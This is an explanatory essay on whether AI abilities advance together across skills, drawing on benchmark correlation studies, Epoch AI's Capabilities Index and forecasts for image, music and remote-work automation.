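Charts of AI overtaking people usually have one line per skill, or even one line for everything. A forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, objects to this. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can write Python and speak dozens of languages, wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reader then gave the task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another reader expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would describe the long run well enough, even if it misleads people about any particular year.

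Image models are much better at some skills than others. *UniGenBench++* (2025) tested them on 27 abilities in ten groups, with an AI judge that agreed with people 86 percent of the time. Ten leading models averaged 97.7 percent for style, 74.4 for logical reasoning and 67.3 for writing text in the picture.

Models' answers may even become less varied as the models improve in other ways. Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on creative tests with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlations were 0.87, 0.77 and 0.47 for three tests of creative writing, but −0.59 and −0.32 for two tests of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The researchers also compared five models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Average scores on the ten-noun exercise rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different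 words a model used across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97.

### Does progress in one skill predict progress in another?

If abilities improved independently, a model's score on one test would do little to help predict its score on another. Researchers have checked this in two ways. The first is to calculate rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI did this for about 15 benchmarks. The second is to measure how much of the variation in all the scores a single number per model can explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both do this, and Beaty and colleagues did it for 67 sets of creative tasks.

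| Source | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on correlations | Mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |
| Epoch AI, on a single component | Reasoning, coding, computer use and other tasks | One number explains about half the variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Ten standard benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
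| Beaty and colleagues | Stories, humour, metaphors, ideas and problem solving, 83 models | 81.5% |
| *UniGenBench++* | 27 abilities in pictures, 35 models | Mean rank correlation of 0.906 |

In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.68 even between scores on tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Scores are also correlated across several kinds of creative writing. Beaty and colleagues found that models good at one of their six areas were usually good at the others, and that this was much less true of people. There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2.5, which came first in problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any other area.

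A strong link between abilities doesn't mean that they pass human level together. If every image model scored 30 points lower for text than for style, the two abilities would put the models in exactly the same order, and text would still reach any given level much later. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way. It gives each model one number for general capability and each test its own S-shaped curve:

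expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b)))

Here C is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how steeply scores rise. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, estimated capability has risen in roughly a straight line over time. If C rises by r a year, scores on a test take 4.4 / (a × r) years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The same steady trend can therefore produce a sudden jump on one test and a slow climb on another, so a chart of separate skills could look far more erratic than the underlying progress.

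The curves can differ widely even between two image tests. By the formula, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2 imply a curve about four times as steep for GenExam as for GenOlympiad, though much of this difference probably comes from how Hu and colleagues filtered their prompts.

Some abilities also don't follow the common trend. In *UniGenBench++*, a model's average score on the other 26 abilities explains about 90 percent of the differences between models on a typical ability, but only 57 percent for text and 39 percent for negation. High scores on other abilities are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can draw Davis's bicycle without wheels.

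The correlations probably exaggerate how much progress in one skill contributes to another. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so unrelated skills look linked if a comparison spans enough years, as Epoch AI warns. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to avoid this by looking at shorter periods. One factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four later ones, when models built for reasoning arrived. The drop could mean that models are specialising, though Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the drop. With four models and four tests, random scores would give about 60 percent on average.

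The reason scores on different skills rise together matters more to a forecaster than how closely they do. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single ability lies behind all the scores, so improving a model at mathematics also improves its stories. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which each skill needs separate work and scores rise together only because companies pay for all of it. The scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which did well at operating software but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on software use.

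This research covers little creative work. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests behind the index. They include a creative-writing test and the Remote Labor Index, but none for generating images, music or video. Epoch AI also cautions that a specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, which would apply to an image or song generator. Beaty and colleagues' results cover only text, and *UniGenBench++* covers only pictures. None of these studies can show whether companies that make better pictures also make better songs, or whether progress in one tends to come before progress in the other.

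When a language model rewrote the GenOlympiad prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled. This is better evidence of a real connection than any of these correlations. So progress in language and reasoning should help with any creative work that needs planning, such as a storyboard or the structure of a song. There is less reason to expect it to fix a robotic voice or a teapot that falls at a constant speed.

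### Forecasts

If a skill produces short pieces that people can judge in minutes, and there are plenty of examples to train on, ordinary judges will probably rate AI work as equal to human work two to five years after the first recognisable but clumsy results. Pictures took about two years from DALL-E 2, video clips about three from the systems of 2022, and songs four or five from Jukebox. Three cases are weak evidence for a rule, however, and companies invested heavily in all of them, so a skill that attracts little investment could take much longer.

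Progress may be even faster when a computer can check the work, and the need for perfect accuracy won't necessarily slow it down. But mathematics is the only such case here, and AI was already far better at it than most people when the 14 months began.

If a work takes hours to judge, success with excerpts should only slightly change a forecast for complete works. An AI judge that agreed with people about complete works would be a better sign, because companies could then train on far more of them. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge still passed two to three times as many projects as people did.

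Two forecasts for the Remote Labor Index assume that progress continues at its average pace since October 2025. In the first, the odds of success grow 27-fold every 13 months, and the automation rate reaches 79 percent in late May 2027 and 95 percent that December. The second treats each project as 20 dependent steps, with an error rate per step that halves every six and a half months, and gives 65 and 80 percent for the same dates.

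Both methods are probably too optimistic. The gain from the better tools and the AI critic that arrived in July 2026 was partly a one-off, the remaining projects are likely to be harder, and a second human professional wouldn't score 100 either. A rate above 60 percent by the end of 2027 seems more likely than not. Even 95 percent wouldn't mean that AI could replace designers from start to finish, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike much professional work, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

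If Davis's list is any guide, a specific image failure published today will probably be gone within a year or so. New failures of the same kind will be easy to find for longer, especially in crowded scenes and physical events. Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 therefore has a good chance of coming true, even if by then models can draw every example he has used.

Forecasts of quality shouldn't be used to predict what people will choose. AI songs reached parity with human-made songs on random pairs in 2025, but in October 2026 they still made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, including fraudulent streams. Predicting sales or jobs requires evidence about labels, recommendations and what buyers think they are paying for.
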